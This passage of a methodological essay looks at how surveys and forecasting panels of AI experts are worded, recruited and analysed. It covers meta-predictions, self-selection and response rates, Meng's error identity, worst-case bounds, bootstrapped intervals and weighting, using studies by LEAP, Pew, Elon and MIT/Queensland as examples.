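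The authors also defended calling the results probabilities at first, but they had changed the wording by early December 2025. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, another author, maintained that the problem did not greatly affect the report, whose five main findings each had several pieces of evidence. That seems fair for most of them. The finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do depended more on the 23%, though it also drew on forecasts about jobs and mathematics.

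The correction made the text match the question, but it was still unclear which question people had answered. At least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. The early waves had another confusing question, about AI in schools, which Murphy and colleagues discarded because respondents had interpreted it in opposite ways.

In February 2026, a later LEAP wave gave the panel a shortened version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The full version asks for the probability that each scenario will be an expert panel's most common choice. The median answer for rapid progress was 20%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 10% and 30%, the same three figures as in the first wave. This match suggests that many panelists had been giving their own probabilities from the start, but the evidence is weak because the membership had changed somewhat and eight months of AI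 progress could have hidden a difference.

### Why ask what a panel will think?

A forecast of other people's answers is called a meta-prediction. The institute used one because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario has come about, and no official statistic will settle it. If the question is about the panel's verdict, the organisers can count the votes, score the forecasts and pay the most accurate forecasters. The prospect of payment may also discourage people from exaggerating.

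Karger added that the method separates a person's own opinion from the group's. Suppose Bob will call AI progress rapid whatever happens. His vote in 2030 will be worthless, but his forecast of how his colleagues will vote may still be informative. Titotal replied that one number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI progress from their view of the panel. A high figure for rapid progress might come from someone who expects it and trusts the panel to notice, or from someone who expects little progress but thinks the panel will be fooled.

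Other researchers have used peers' opinions more directly, to score forecasters. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* describes intersubjective measures, which compare a person's forecasts with those of other forecasters, usually the group's combined forecast. A good forecaster can be unlucky with actual events, and these measures remove that source of noise. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) discuss them as one way to find skilled forecasters when a contest's questions will not resolve for many years.

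If forecasters earn points today for being close to their peers, they lose no points for a mistake they all share, and someone more accurate than the group may lose points. LEAP's scenario question mostly avoids this risk because the panelists of 2030 will have seen what AI can do by then, so their verdict will contain new information about the world. That verdict will still depend on who the panelists are. The institute has promised a similar mix of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, but people's standards can change too, since an AI system that seems astonishing in 2025 may be an ordinary office tool by 2030.

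For some subjects, a researcher wants to know what share of the panel holds a view. LEAP also asked what percentage of its experts would agree, by the end of 2030, that hallucination (AI systems making things up) is a serious limitation. "Serious" is a matter of judgement, so it makes sense to forecast expert opinion. For the pace of AI progress, most readers want the experts' own probabilities. The institute could have asked for these even with no way to score them, as it did elsewhere in the same questionnaire. One question asked how likely AI was to reach each of six levels of importance by 2040, from that of a leading brand of windscreen wiper to that of the rise of humans. Murphy and colleagues told the panel that they would never resolve this question because it was inherently subjective, and offered prizes for the best explanations instead.

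Titotal suggested that experts first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then estimate either the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice or the share of the panel that will recognise rapid progress if it happens. Readers would learn what the experts believe, and the organisers would have forecasts they could score.

### Newer questions and their headlines

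In their own survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked only for the chance that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice. This is better than asking for vote shares, because a few eccentric votes don't matter. In the example above, the expert's answer was the same as the expert's own probability. The two differ only if the panel as a whole might choose the wrong scenario.

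Even so, people tend to leave out the best-fit condition when they summarise the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study for a wider audience, reports that economists give a 14% chance to the rapid scenario "materializing". It later correctly describes the 47% for moderate progress as the chance that this scenario will most closely match the world. A reader who sees only the first sentence might conclude that economists give a 14% chance to robot plumbers and prizewinning AI novelists by 2030. The 14% is the chance they gave to the world looking more like that scenario than like either of the other two.

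The LEAP wave of April and May 2026 used a meta-prediction about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The experts estimated the chance that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the median answer was 80%. Assuming that this happens, their median estimate for the year was 2050.

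The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in its heading for these results that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. The heading leaves out the panel's agreement, which may not matter much with such a concrete definition. It also leaves out that the 2050 date assumes the panel will agree before 2100. An expert with both median answers sees an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and half of that chance falls by 2050. This expert therefore sees a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and thinks the panel probably won't have agreed by then.

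### Tasks and occupations

An older survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the final article, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. In some questions they asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and in others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which they called the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues report that the median year for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

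An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. As in Istanbul, the answers contradict this reasoning. The same gap appeared in two earlier surveys with these questions, in 2016 and 2022, so it wasn't an accident of one sample.

Grace and colleagues could not say for certain why the answers about tasks and occupations differed. The task questions included the assumption that scientific work would continue without major disruption, but the occupation questions did not. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had also estimated dates for several particular jobs, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are to automate. Or the word "occupations" may have made them think of physical work when "tasks" did not. Some may have imagined companies replacing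 their staff, although the question was only whether machines could do the work. That mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues also describe the labour question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The dates are now mainly of historical interest because the researchers gave them before three more years of rapid AI progress, though Sarma and colleagues still called the survey the most recent large one of its kind in early 2026. The comparison with the previous edition remains useful, since the median for tasks moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023 and the median for occupations 48 years closer. Both editions used the same definitions, so a new definition can't explain the change. The change is better evidence that researchers had become more impressed by AI than either date is of when machines will do all the work. Asking about a single definition in different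 ways can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the median for tasks moved between the two editions.

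## Who sits on these panels, and how were they chosen?

No register of AI experts exists, so organisers define "expert" themselves, and each definition produces a different population. For example, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed authors and speakers at AI conferences for the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

Pew would have invited a professor who works on image recognition and presented a paper at a large conference in 2023. The Delphi study by MIT and the University of Queensland probably would not have accepted the same professor. That study, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), required at least two years in a relevant role, which at a university meant a focus on AI governance or risk, or at least three substantial research contributions on those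 subjects. LEAP would have wanted the professor only if other researchers cited or rated their work unusually highly. A think-tank lawyer with three years' experience of AI regulation would qualify for the Delphi study and might be invited by LEAP, but would be on Pew's list only after speaking or publishing at the right conference. Elon University defines an expert most loosely. For its latest canvassing, reported in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), it invited innovators, academics, policy analysts and professional commentators from many fields.

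| Study | Who counted as an expert | People approached | People who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | Authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences who live in the US | 7,933 | 1,013 |
| Anderson and Rainie (Elon) | Technologists, academics, analysts and commentators | More than 4,000 | 386 |
| Saeri and colleagues (MIT and Queensland) | People with experience or publications in AI risk | 826, plus an unknown number | 272, including 163 of the 826 |
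| Murphy and colleagues (LEAP) | Prominent computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists | 4,013 on the organisers' lists, plus referrals | 339, including 280 from the lists |

Wherever we can calculate a response rate, at least four in five of the people approached did not take part.

### Conference lists

Pew's researchers listed every author and speaker at 21 conferences, removed those living outside the United States and searched for email addresses. They invited everyone whose address they found, so they did not choose anyone at random. After that, the sample depended only on which experts chose to respond, and 12% completed the survey.

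Pew sent its first 600 invitations in August 2024 and got very few replies. It then waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic, and tested a $25 gift card on half of a group of 400 people before offering it to everyone. These steps probably helped, but an invitation that emphasizes the topic appeals most to people who already care about it. Only 41 people refused or stopped partway, while 6,850 never opened the survey, so its questions can't have put them off. If they were just busy or missed the email, their absence may not have distorted the results much, but Pew doesn't know why they didn't respond.

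A conference list favours people who publish or speak for a living, and misses engineers whose employers keep their work private. It also includes more people from large conferences than from small ones. Researcher Brian Kennedy explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the survey that the list covered business, ethics and social science as well as technical research. It also included meetings for under-represented groups, such as Women in Machine Learning. Pew still received too few answers from Black and Hispanic experts to report their views separately.

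The survey received enough responses from women to show how much the make-up of a panel can matter. Overall, 56% of the experts who replied expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but the figure was 63% among men and 36% among women. If half of the respondents had been women, and the rates for men and women had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 50%. With 90% men, a share that Saeri and colleagues say some AI surveys reach, it would have been about 60%.

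Experts' answers also vary with where they work. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A panel with more academics will therefore tend to report more distrust of the industry.

Pew could not weight its answers to match all AI experts, because nobody knows what share of them are women or work at universities. Katja Grace and colleagues invited a defined population of conference authors, so they at least know whom they invited. An organisation such as the Council on Foreign Relations could use its complete membership list, but that would be a list of members rather than of AI experts.

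### Address books and essays

Elon's canvassing ran from 26 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and asked how well people will cope as AI takes on a larger role in their lives. Of more than 4,000 people invited, 386 answered at least one question and 251 answered the open-ended one. Fewer than 10% responded, compared with roughly 16% in the centre's 2024 study.

Of those who responded, 82% said that AI will play a significantly larger role in daily life and in society's main systems within ten years, and another 13% expected this in 20 to 30 years. The other questions were about the time when AI has become that advanced, so respondents were imagining different years. 56% expected AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions by then. About half expected people to be somewhat to very resilient in the face of the change, while 45% expected them to be only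 a little resilient or not at all resilient.

The respondents split almost evenly on whether people would be satisfied with AI systems. About 33% expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 31% expected the opposite, and 33% expected equal amounts of both. The two-point gap between the first two groups is about eight people, even if all 386 respondents answered the question.

The 45% is hard to interpret. Many respondents wrote that most people will passively accept AI's influence and so feel no need to be resilient. One expert might have chosen "not at all" because they expected people to suffer, and another because they expected people not to notice.

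Anderson and Rainie call the canvassing non-scientific, but their subtitle is "Experts Call for Radical Change". An invitation to write about human resilience probably appeals most to people who think resilience is in danger and who enjoy writing about technology and society. Someone who expects people to adapt to AI as they did to email has less reason to write an essay. The evidence for this is only indirect. In Pew's survey, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited, a much more optimistic result than Elon's. But Pew asked different questions more than a year earlier, so differences in the respondents, the wording or the date could explain the gap.

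Some of the essays Elon received were optimistic. Adam Thierer, a technology policy expert, wrote that for people who believe in innovation "this will be our finest moment". Such essays serve the centre's stated aim of sharing diverse opinions.

Of the 197 essayists who told Elon whether they had used a language model, 19% said they had used one somewhat and 7% said they had used one to make a significant difference to their response. If many of them used the same few models, some of the similarity between their essays may come from the models rather than from the essayists.

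### Referrals and self-nomination

The MIT and Queensland researchers recruited experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put up a public form where experts could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. They could track only the emails and the colleague nominations, which produced the 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys, a response rate of 20%. The other 109 experts, 40% of the panel, apparently came through the form and the networks. This part of the panel has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it.

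Screening questions excluded people without the right experience but couldn't exclude those who were unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who nominate themselves for a survey of AI risks may be more concerned than experts in general. That seems likely, since a researcher who considers the risks overblown would be unlikely to seek out the survey. Comparing the ratings of the 163 with those of the 109 would be a simple way to estimate this effect, although the 163 also chose to answer.

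After choosing to join the panel, experts also chose their own areas of expertise from a list of 24 risks and rated the severity of only those risks. The number of qualified raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain. People often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious, so the experts who rated each risk may have been the ones most inclined to rate it as severe.

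At least one result doesn't fit this pattern. People's overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts named their top three concerns from the whole list, but only 20th in the specialists' severity ratings. This is weak evidence, because the two questions differ, that specialists may sometimes be less worried about a risk than their colleagues.

Referrals have a different weakness because people tend to recommend those they know and agree with. LEAP's organisers tried to counter this by asking invited experts to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This added 172 invitees and is easy to copy. It should stop one school of thought from filling the panel, but it can't reach people whom nobody in the network has heard of.

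### Prominence

LEAP's organisers looked for the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and Murphy and colleagues set out detailed rules for finding them:

- For computer scientists, they took the 200 most cited authors in AI and another 100 at an early or middle stage of their careers, then added the lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two major conferences.
- For economists, they took highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth, along with members of a standing panel of leading American economists.
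- For industry, they listed main contributors to the newest models from 20 leading labs, and randomly chose technical staff at private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- For policy, they randomly chose five researchers from each of 62 think tanks or groups within them.

They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and 12 joined. When too few people answered, they extended the lists. The table shows how many people on the extended lists completed at least one survey.

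| Field | On the extended list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

By contrast, 60 of the 67 superforecasters whom LEAP invited took part, probably because forecasting is what they like doing.

Published selection rules make a panel much easier to criticise, which is a strength. Choosing people by citations favours those whose ideas have already succeeded, so someone with a new and unpopular view of AI is less likely to be chosen. The separate group of younger authors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since they also needed many citations for their age. Taking five people from every think tank gives one with six researchers nearly as much weight as one with sixty. The organisers also meant to invite the top 50 economists from one ranking, but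 invited 57 because of a clerical error.

### Who answers and who stays

LEAP offers the best evidence of the four on how respondents differ from invitees, because its organisers recorded the characteristics of both. The two groups were similar in sex and education, and the respondents were slightly younger. But 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long funded work on AI risk. The definition of ties was broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panelists skip questions because they have inside information, and some lab employees may not have joined for the same reason.

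The organisers corrected for these differences by weighting the responses. For example, if a group makes up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees, each of its members gets a weight of 0.5 and everyone else gets about 1.2. The organisers used a method called raking, which adjusts for several characteristics at once, including age, continent and employer. It lowered the share of effective altruists to 12% and raised the share of lab employees to 16%, but hardly changed the panel's forecasts.

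This is only partly reassuring, because weighting assumes that the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't. If the people most convinced that AI will soon transform the world were too busy building it to respond, giving more weight to their colleagues' answers won't recover their views. The first three waves also dealt mostly with AI's abilities and adoption. Answers to a question about catastrophe might depend more on how many respondents work on preventing one.

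Earlier surveys give more reason for caution. Murphy and colleagues note that theoretical AI researchers were more likely to respond to a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and more likely to worry about AI's effects. Respondents to a 2018 study by Grace and colleagues had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations, and researchers with those traits were more optimistic about when human-level AI would arrive.

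Panels surveyed more than once also lose members. Of the 272 experts in the MIT and Queensland Delphi, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. LEAP lost 23% of its experts between the first and second waves but only 4% between the second and third. It pays experts $2,000 for a full year, which probably helps keep them. The Delphi researchers reduced the work by pre-filling each expert's earlier answers, and many of the panelists are among the article's 188 authors.

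Linstone and Turoff worried that dissenters would be the ones to drop out. A dropout rate doesn't show whether they were, but organisers can compare the first answers of people who dropped out with everyone else's, which they can't do for people who never replied.

Among the Delphi experts whose region the researchers recorded, 79% were from North America or Europe. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Men made up 68% of the panel. Only nine experts worked for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, although the panel assigned general-purpose AI developers much of the responsibility for reducing the risks.

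LEAP's weighting can't correct the panel's regional imbalance, because the invitation list was 60% North American and 23% European. Even a panel that matched the list perfectly would have only 3% of its members from Africa, Latin America and Oceania combined. The list may roughly reflect where prominent AI experts live, but it's a poor basis for judging how AI will affect workers in Nigeria or elections in Brazil.

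### Choosing experts on purpose

Purposive sampling means deliberately choosing people for what they know or represent. The usual defence is that a random sample can easily miss a rare but important point of view. If 1% of experts understand a particular danger, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. An organiser who knows about the danger can invite two of these experts, which is clearly better for a panel that is supposed to collect arguments.

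Saeri and colleagues preferred risk specialists to skilled general forecasters because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that most forecasters lack. They accepted that the specialists' probabilities might be less well calibrated.

LEAP chose its experts for their influence. If ministers are going to ask famous computer scientists and economists for advice anyway, it is useful to know what these people expect, whether or not lesser-known researchers agree. A random sample of all AI researchers would instead show what the field as a whole expects. But influential people are not necessarily accurate, and panelists whom policymakers already consult will mostly tell them what they could have heard anyway. LEAP's superforecasters are useful here because they were chosen for their accuracy.

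The main argument against purposive choice is that it gives the organisers a lot of power over the result. Even if they aim for a diverse panel, they may leave out a group they have never considered. They also decide how many people to include from each group and how much weight the group gets. LEAP gives each of its four fields a quarter of the weight, although industry supplied 36% of the invitees and policy 16%. Equal weights are sensible, but nobody can show that they are the right ones.

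This choice seems to matter little for LEAP's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four fields were small and rarely statistically significant, though with only 68 to 119 experts in each field, they could have missed moderate differences. The choice matters more for Pew's question about trust in companies, because university researchers and company staff answered it so differently. Pew reported each group separately, which avoids having to decide how many of each the panel should contain.

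## What can a margin of error mean for a nonrandom sample?

A random sample of 386 people would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Anderson and Rainie reported none for Elon's 386 respondents because those respondents chose for themselves whether to take part. Other organisers do publish margins of error for nonrandom panels, and interpreting them takes some arithmetic.

### What random selection contributes

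For a random sample, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's result and the whole population's. If 386 people split evenly, it is √(0.5 × 0.5/386), or 0.0254, and 1.96 times this is 0.05, or 5 points. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, because about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. The margin is smaller for lopsided results (3.8 points if 82% agree), and an organiser who wants to halve it needs four times as many respondents.

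The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Xiao-Li Meng (2018) compares this to tasting soup. One spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it.

Random selection gives each optimist and each pessimist the same chance of being picked for a survey, so a sample can contain too many optimists only by luck. The margin of error formula gives the usual size of that chance imbalance. If optimists are more willing to answer, the sample will contain too many of them for a reason the formula doesn't account for. It gives the same margin of 5 percentage points for 386 volunteers as for 386 people selected at random.

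### The correlation between answering and opinion

Meng derived an exact expression for the error of any sample, random or not:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. For a yes/no question, σ is at most 0.5, which it reaches when opinion is evenly split. The correlation between answering and holding the opinion is ρ. It is positive if people who hold the opinion are more likely than others to answer, negative if they are less likely, and zero if they are equally likely.

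The derivation uses two columns of numbers, with a row for each person in the population. The first column has a 1 for everyone who answered and a 0 for everyone else. The second has a 1 for everyone who agrees with the statement and a 0 for everyone who doesn't. The respondents' average opinion minus the population's average opinion equals the covariance of the two columns divided by f, the fraction of the population that answered. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The first column's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), which becomes √((1 − f)/f) when divided by f. The derivation assumes only that people report their opinions honestly.

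Elon invited more than 4,000 people. If we take 4,000 as the population, f is 386/4,000, or 0.0965, and the middle term is 3.06. Suppose opinion among the 4,000 is evenly split and the correlation is 0.05, which most researchers would call very weak. The error is 0.05 × 3.06 × 0.5, or 7.7 points, so an even split would look like 58% against 42%. This error is larger than the 5-point margin and is in addition to any error from chance.

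A modest difference in willingness to answer is enough to produce this correlation. If 11.1% of the 2,000 people who agree reply, and 8.2% of the 2,000 who disagree do, the organisers receive about 223 answers from people who agree and 163 from people who disagree.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate result. It is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which in this example is 0.107/0.0025, or about 43. A random sample of 43 has a margin of error of 15 points.

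Inviting more people doesn't reduce the error if they respond in the same pattern. With 3,860 answers from 40,000 invitations, the error would still be 7.7 points, but the conventional margin would shrink to 1.6. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Small panels have wider margins, which offer some protection against this overconfidence.

### How strong is the selection likely to be?

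Researchers can't calculate the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded. They also need to know the true figure for the population, as they do after an election. For the American presidential election of 2016, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large survey and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

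The same correlation has different effects at different response rates, so comparing correlations doesn't show that 0.05 is ten times too pessimistic for an expert panel. The ratio between the two groups' response rates is easier to judge. In Meng's example, Trump's opponents were about 1.1 times as likely to answer as his supporters, enough to turn an even split into 47.5% against 52.5%. In the Elon example, the ratio is about 1.4.

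The ratio was larger at LEAP, where people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees. If holding an opinion affected participation this strongly, an even split among invitees would become about 70% to 30% among participants. But belonging to a movement isn't the same as holding an opinion, and LEAP's forecasts hardly changed when the organisers corrected for the higher participation of people with these ties.

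Elon's most lopsided result, the 82% who expected a much larger role for AI within ten years, looks fairly safe by this test. For the 4,000 invitees to be evenly split, those who agreed would have to have been more than four and a half times as likely to respond as those who disagreed. That is possible, but it would require a far stronger effect than in any of the examples above.

### Assuming nothing about the people who did not answer

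If we assume nothing about how strong the selection is, we know the opinions of the 386 people who answered and nothing about the other 3,614. If none of the 3,614 agree with the statement, the share among all 4,000 is 0.82 × 386/4,000, or about 8%. If all of them agree, it is about 98%. These worst-case bounds are about 90 points apart, which is the share of invitees who did not answer.

In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) applied this reasoning to an election poll. *The New York Times* and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters in the summer of 2024 and got 1,532 answers. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Trump, with a conventional margin of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the voters who didn't answer, Dominitz and Manski got 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.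 They recommend reporting the midpoint of the bounds because this minimizes the largest possible error. By the same method, Elon's 82% would become 53%, plus or minus 45 points.

Such ranges are wide because they allow for everyone who did not take part disagreeing. Hardly anyone believes this, but a narrower range requires an assumption, which the organisers should have to state. The table shows two of Elon's results under several assumptions. The second result is the 45% who expected little or no resilience.

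| Assumed share among people who did not answer | AI's role will be much larger within ten years (82%) | People will show little or no resilience (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 8% to 98% | 4% to 95% |
| Within 20 points of the respondents' share | 64% to 98% | 27% to 63% |
| Within 10 points | 73% to 91% | 36% to 54% |

All these ranges would be slightly wider if fewer than 386 people answered the question. There would still be a majority for a larger role if respondents differed from everyone else by 20 points, but on the resilience question a 10-point difference is enough to leave it unclear which side has the majority. Readers would learn more from a table like this than from one margin of error for the whole study, and any organiser who knows how many people they invited can make one in a few minutes.

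The bounds also show why a high response rate can matter more than a large panel. Suppose Elon had drawn 100 of its 4,000 names at random and persuaded 60 to answer. Dominitz and Manski's formula, which combines sampling error with the largest possible bias, gives plus or minus 20 points for those 60 answers, compared with 45 points for the 386. (These figures describe the typical error in the worst case, so they aren't 95% margins.) Instead of spreading their time and money over thousands of people, the organisers could spend it on 100, for example by telephoning or paying them.

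### What a bootstrapped interval covers

In the Delphi study by MIT and the University of Queensland, 120 experts named dangerous AI capabilities as one of their areas of expertise. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts on this risk put the average probability that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 without further precautions at 21.5%, with a bootstrapped 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%.

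In the usual version of this method, a computer draws 120 answers at random from the panel's 120, putting each one back before the next draw, so some experts count two or three times and others not at all. The computer takes the average, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This procedure imitates drawing new panels from a larger population, on the assumption that the population resembles the panel.

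The interval therefore shows how much the average would vary if the organisers recruited another 120 people of the same kind in the same way. A result that depended on three people with extreme views would have a wide interval, so readers should trust it less.

If people who consider AI dangerous are more likely to join such a panel, they will also be more likely to join the next one, and every panel simulated by resampling will overrepresent them in the same way. Self-selection can even make the interval narrower. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), in *Guidance on Reporting Precision for Nonprobability Samples* (2016), warns that volunteers may vary less than the wider population, in which case resampling them underestimates the variation.

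Bootstrapping also normally treats the answers as independent, but the experts in this Delphi saw each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. A persuasive comment in the second round could have moved many of them at once. A new panel would have a different discussion and might settle on a different average, and resampling the first panel's final answers can't capture that variation.

The range of 16.9% to 26.4% is an interval for the experts' average answer, not a range that contains most of their individual answers. An interval this wide for 120 people implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, so many experts must have been far from the average. The interval also doesn't mean that the true probability of catastrophe is 95% certain to lie within it. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

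The main article calls the intervals "confidence intervals", the supplement calls them "credible intervals", and the methods section does not describe the bootstrap. The two terms have different meanings. If researchers repeated a survey many times, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data, a statistical model and the researcher's prior beliefs. Both statements depend on assumptions about how people entered the sample.

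### Professional guidance

AAPOR, the main professional association of American pollsters, expects all survey researchers, including nonmembers, to follow its code. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows researchers to publish a margin of error for a nonrandom sample only if they describe the model behind it, how they validated the model's assumptions and how they calculated the figure. Otherwise they should state that they chose the sample by a nonprobability method, give no measure of precision and explain how this may affect their conclusions. The code also allows only those claims about a wider population that the sampling frame and methods support.

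AAPOR's members adopted the current wording in June 2026, the same month the Delphi came out, but the association has allowed such figures under similar conditions since 2015. By this standard, the Delphi's intervals should have come with an explanation of the bootstrap and its assumptions. Elon's canvassing report came out two months before the new wording but meets most of it, because it identifies its sample as nonrandom and gives no margin of error.

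AAPOR's nonbinding 2016 guidance includes sample statements for researchers to adapt. In the one for a bootstrapped interval, the researcher states that the interval assumes the weights have removed any relevant differences between the sample and the population. The researcher then adds either a link to a study that tested this assumption or the sentence "No analysis was conducted to validate that assertion." This is honest, but it lets researchers publish a precise-looking range while admitting they have no evidence for it. AAPOR noted at the time that tests of this assumption were quite rare, even for random samples.

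A common way to test a survey is to compare some of its results with facts from other sources, such as census figures. The organisers of an expert panel can check their respondents' employers, countries and publications against the invitation list. But the result that needs testing is the share who expect a catastrophe, and the organisers have no outside figure to compare it with.

### Are random polls any better?

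Defenders of expert panels can point out that pollsters no longer have truly random samples either. Pew's typical response rate for telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, and AAPOR (2023) says in a presentation that many surveys with random selection now get so few replies that they are basically nonprobability samples. Elon got responses from 386 of 4,000 experts, or nearly 10%, which is about seven times the rate of the *New York Times* poll, with 1,532 voters out of 113,000. If newspapers may print a margin of error for that poll, it seems unfair to deny one to Elon's survey.

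This is a good argument against trusting the pollsters' margins, but it doesn't make the experts' margins any better. Pollsters also have two advantages over people who survey AI experts. They know the age, sex and education of the population from the census, and every few years an election shows them how far off they were, whereas no election will show what all AI experts think. Meng could estimate the correlation for Trump's supporters only because the votes had been counted, and he suggests using such estimates to judge how far the polls might be wrong next time.

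### Weighting

Weighting is the most common remedy. Suppose university researchers make up half of the people invited but 70% of the respondents. If 60% of the researchers who respond agree with a statement, compared with 40% of the other respondents, the raw result is 54% agreement. If the organisers give each group half of the weight, the result becomes 50%.

Like LEAP's, this correction assumes that the people who answered think like the rest of their group. If only 50% of all the researchers and 30% of all the others actually agree, the correct figure is 40%, and weighting has removed less than a third of the error. Dominitz and Manski cite earlier work showing that weighting can also increase the error. This happens when weighting gives more influence to a group whose respondents are especially untypical.

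In Meng's version of the identity for weighted samples, the middle term grows with the variation in the weights, so weights that don't reduce the correlation make the error larger. The increase is often small. If LEAP had corrected only for its surplus of effective altruists, for instance, the error would have grown by about 5% with the correlation unchanged. A weighting scheme needs to reduce the correlation only slightly to be worthwhile, so organisers with good information about their invitees should probably use one.

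Even then, the weights match the respondents only to the invitation list, which the organisers chose themselves. Saeri and colleagues suggest that future studies could use reweighted sampling to represent different groups better. Researchers who do this will have to decide which population the groups should match.

### Models of the missing answers

In model-based inference, analysts use the responses to estimate how opinion varies with traits such as field, age and employer. They then predict the answer of everyone on the list and average the predictions. This handles small groups better than weighting. If only three experts from Latin America respond, weighting may count each of their answers many times, while a model can combine their answers with those of similar experts elsewhere.

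A model can also include the selection itself. An analyst might judge that the correlation between answering and opinion is probably between −0.05 and 0.05, and carry this uncertainty through to the result. For Elon's 45%, this adds about 7.6 points in either direction, before allowing for chance. Statisticians have good reason to prefer this approach, because every interval for a nonrandom sample depends on some belief about selection, and this approach lets readers see that belief and replace it with their own.

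The hard part is choosing the numbers. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) cautions that such intervals rest on assumptions that may be hard to validate, and that the results may be sensitive to them. Someone who thinks the correlation could be 0.1 will get a range twice as wide, and past surveys of AI experts offer little evidence about which correlation is right.

Pollsters sometimes deal with this by also surveying a random sample and using it to correct the volunteers' answers. The research organisation NORC (2025) does this and reports a margin of error for the combined result, but it notes that statisticians have not agreed on how to calculate the variance when a survey uses nonrandom samples. The organisers of expert panels could try something similar. The 60 answers from 100 randomly chosen invitees would be too few to make a good panel, but the organisers could use them to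 check whether the other 386 respondents were unusually worried.

### The panel as the population

Some organisers could reply that they don't want to estimate anyone else's opinion. When five of nine judges vote to overturn a law, the vote has no margin of error, because the nine judges are the whole court. Likewise, organisers can report what their panellists think and let readers decide whether those people are worth listening to. Meng's identity supports this reply, because if the panel is the population and everyone answers, f is 1 and the middle term is zero, so the error is zero.

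This argument is right for some questions. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and for that question the panel is the population. The only uncertainty about the final count will come from members who have left or don't vote. The argument also works for a panel that collects reasons, or one whose members will later advise a government.

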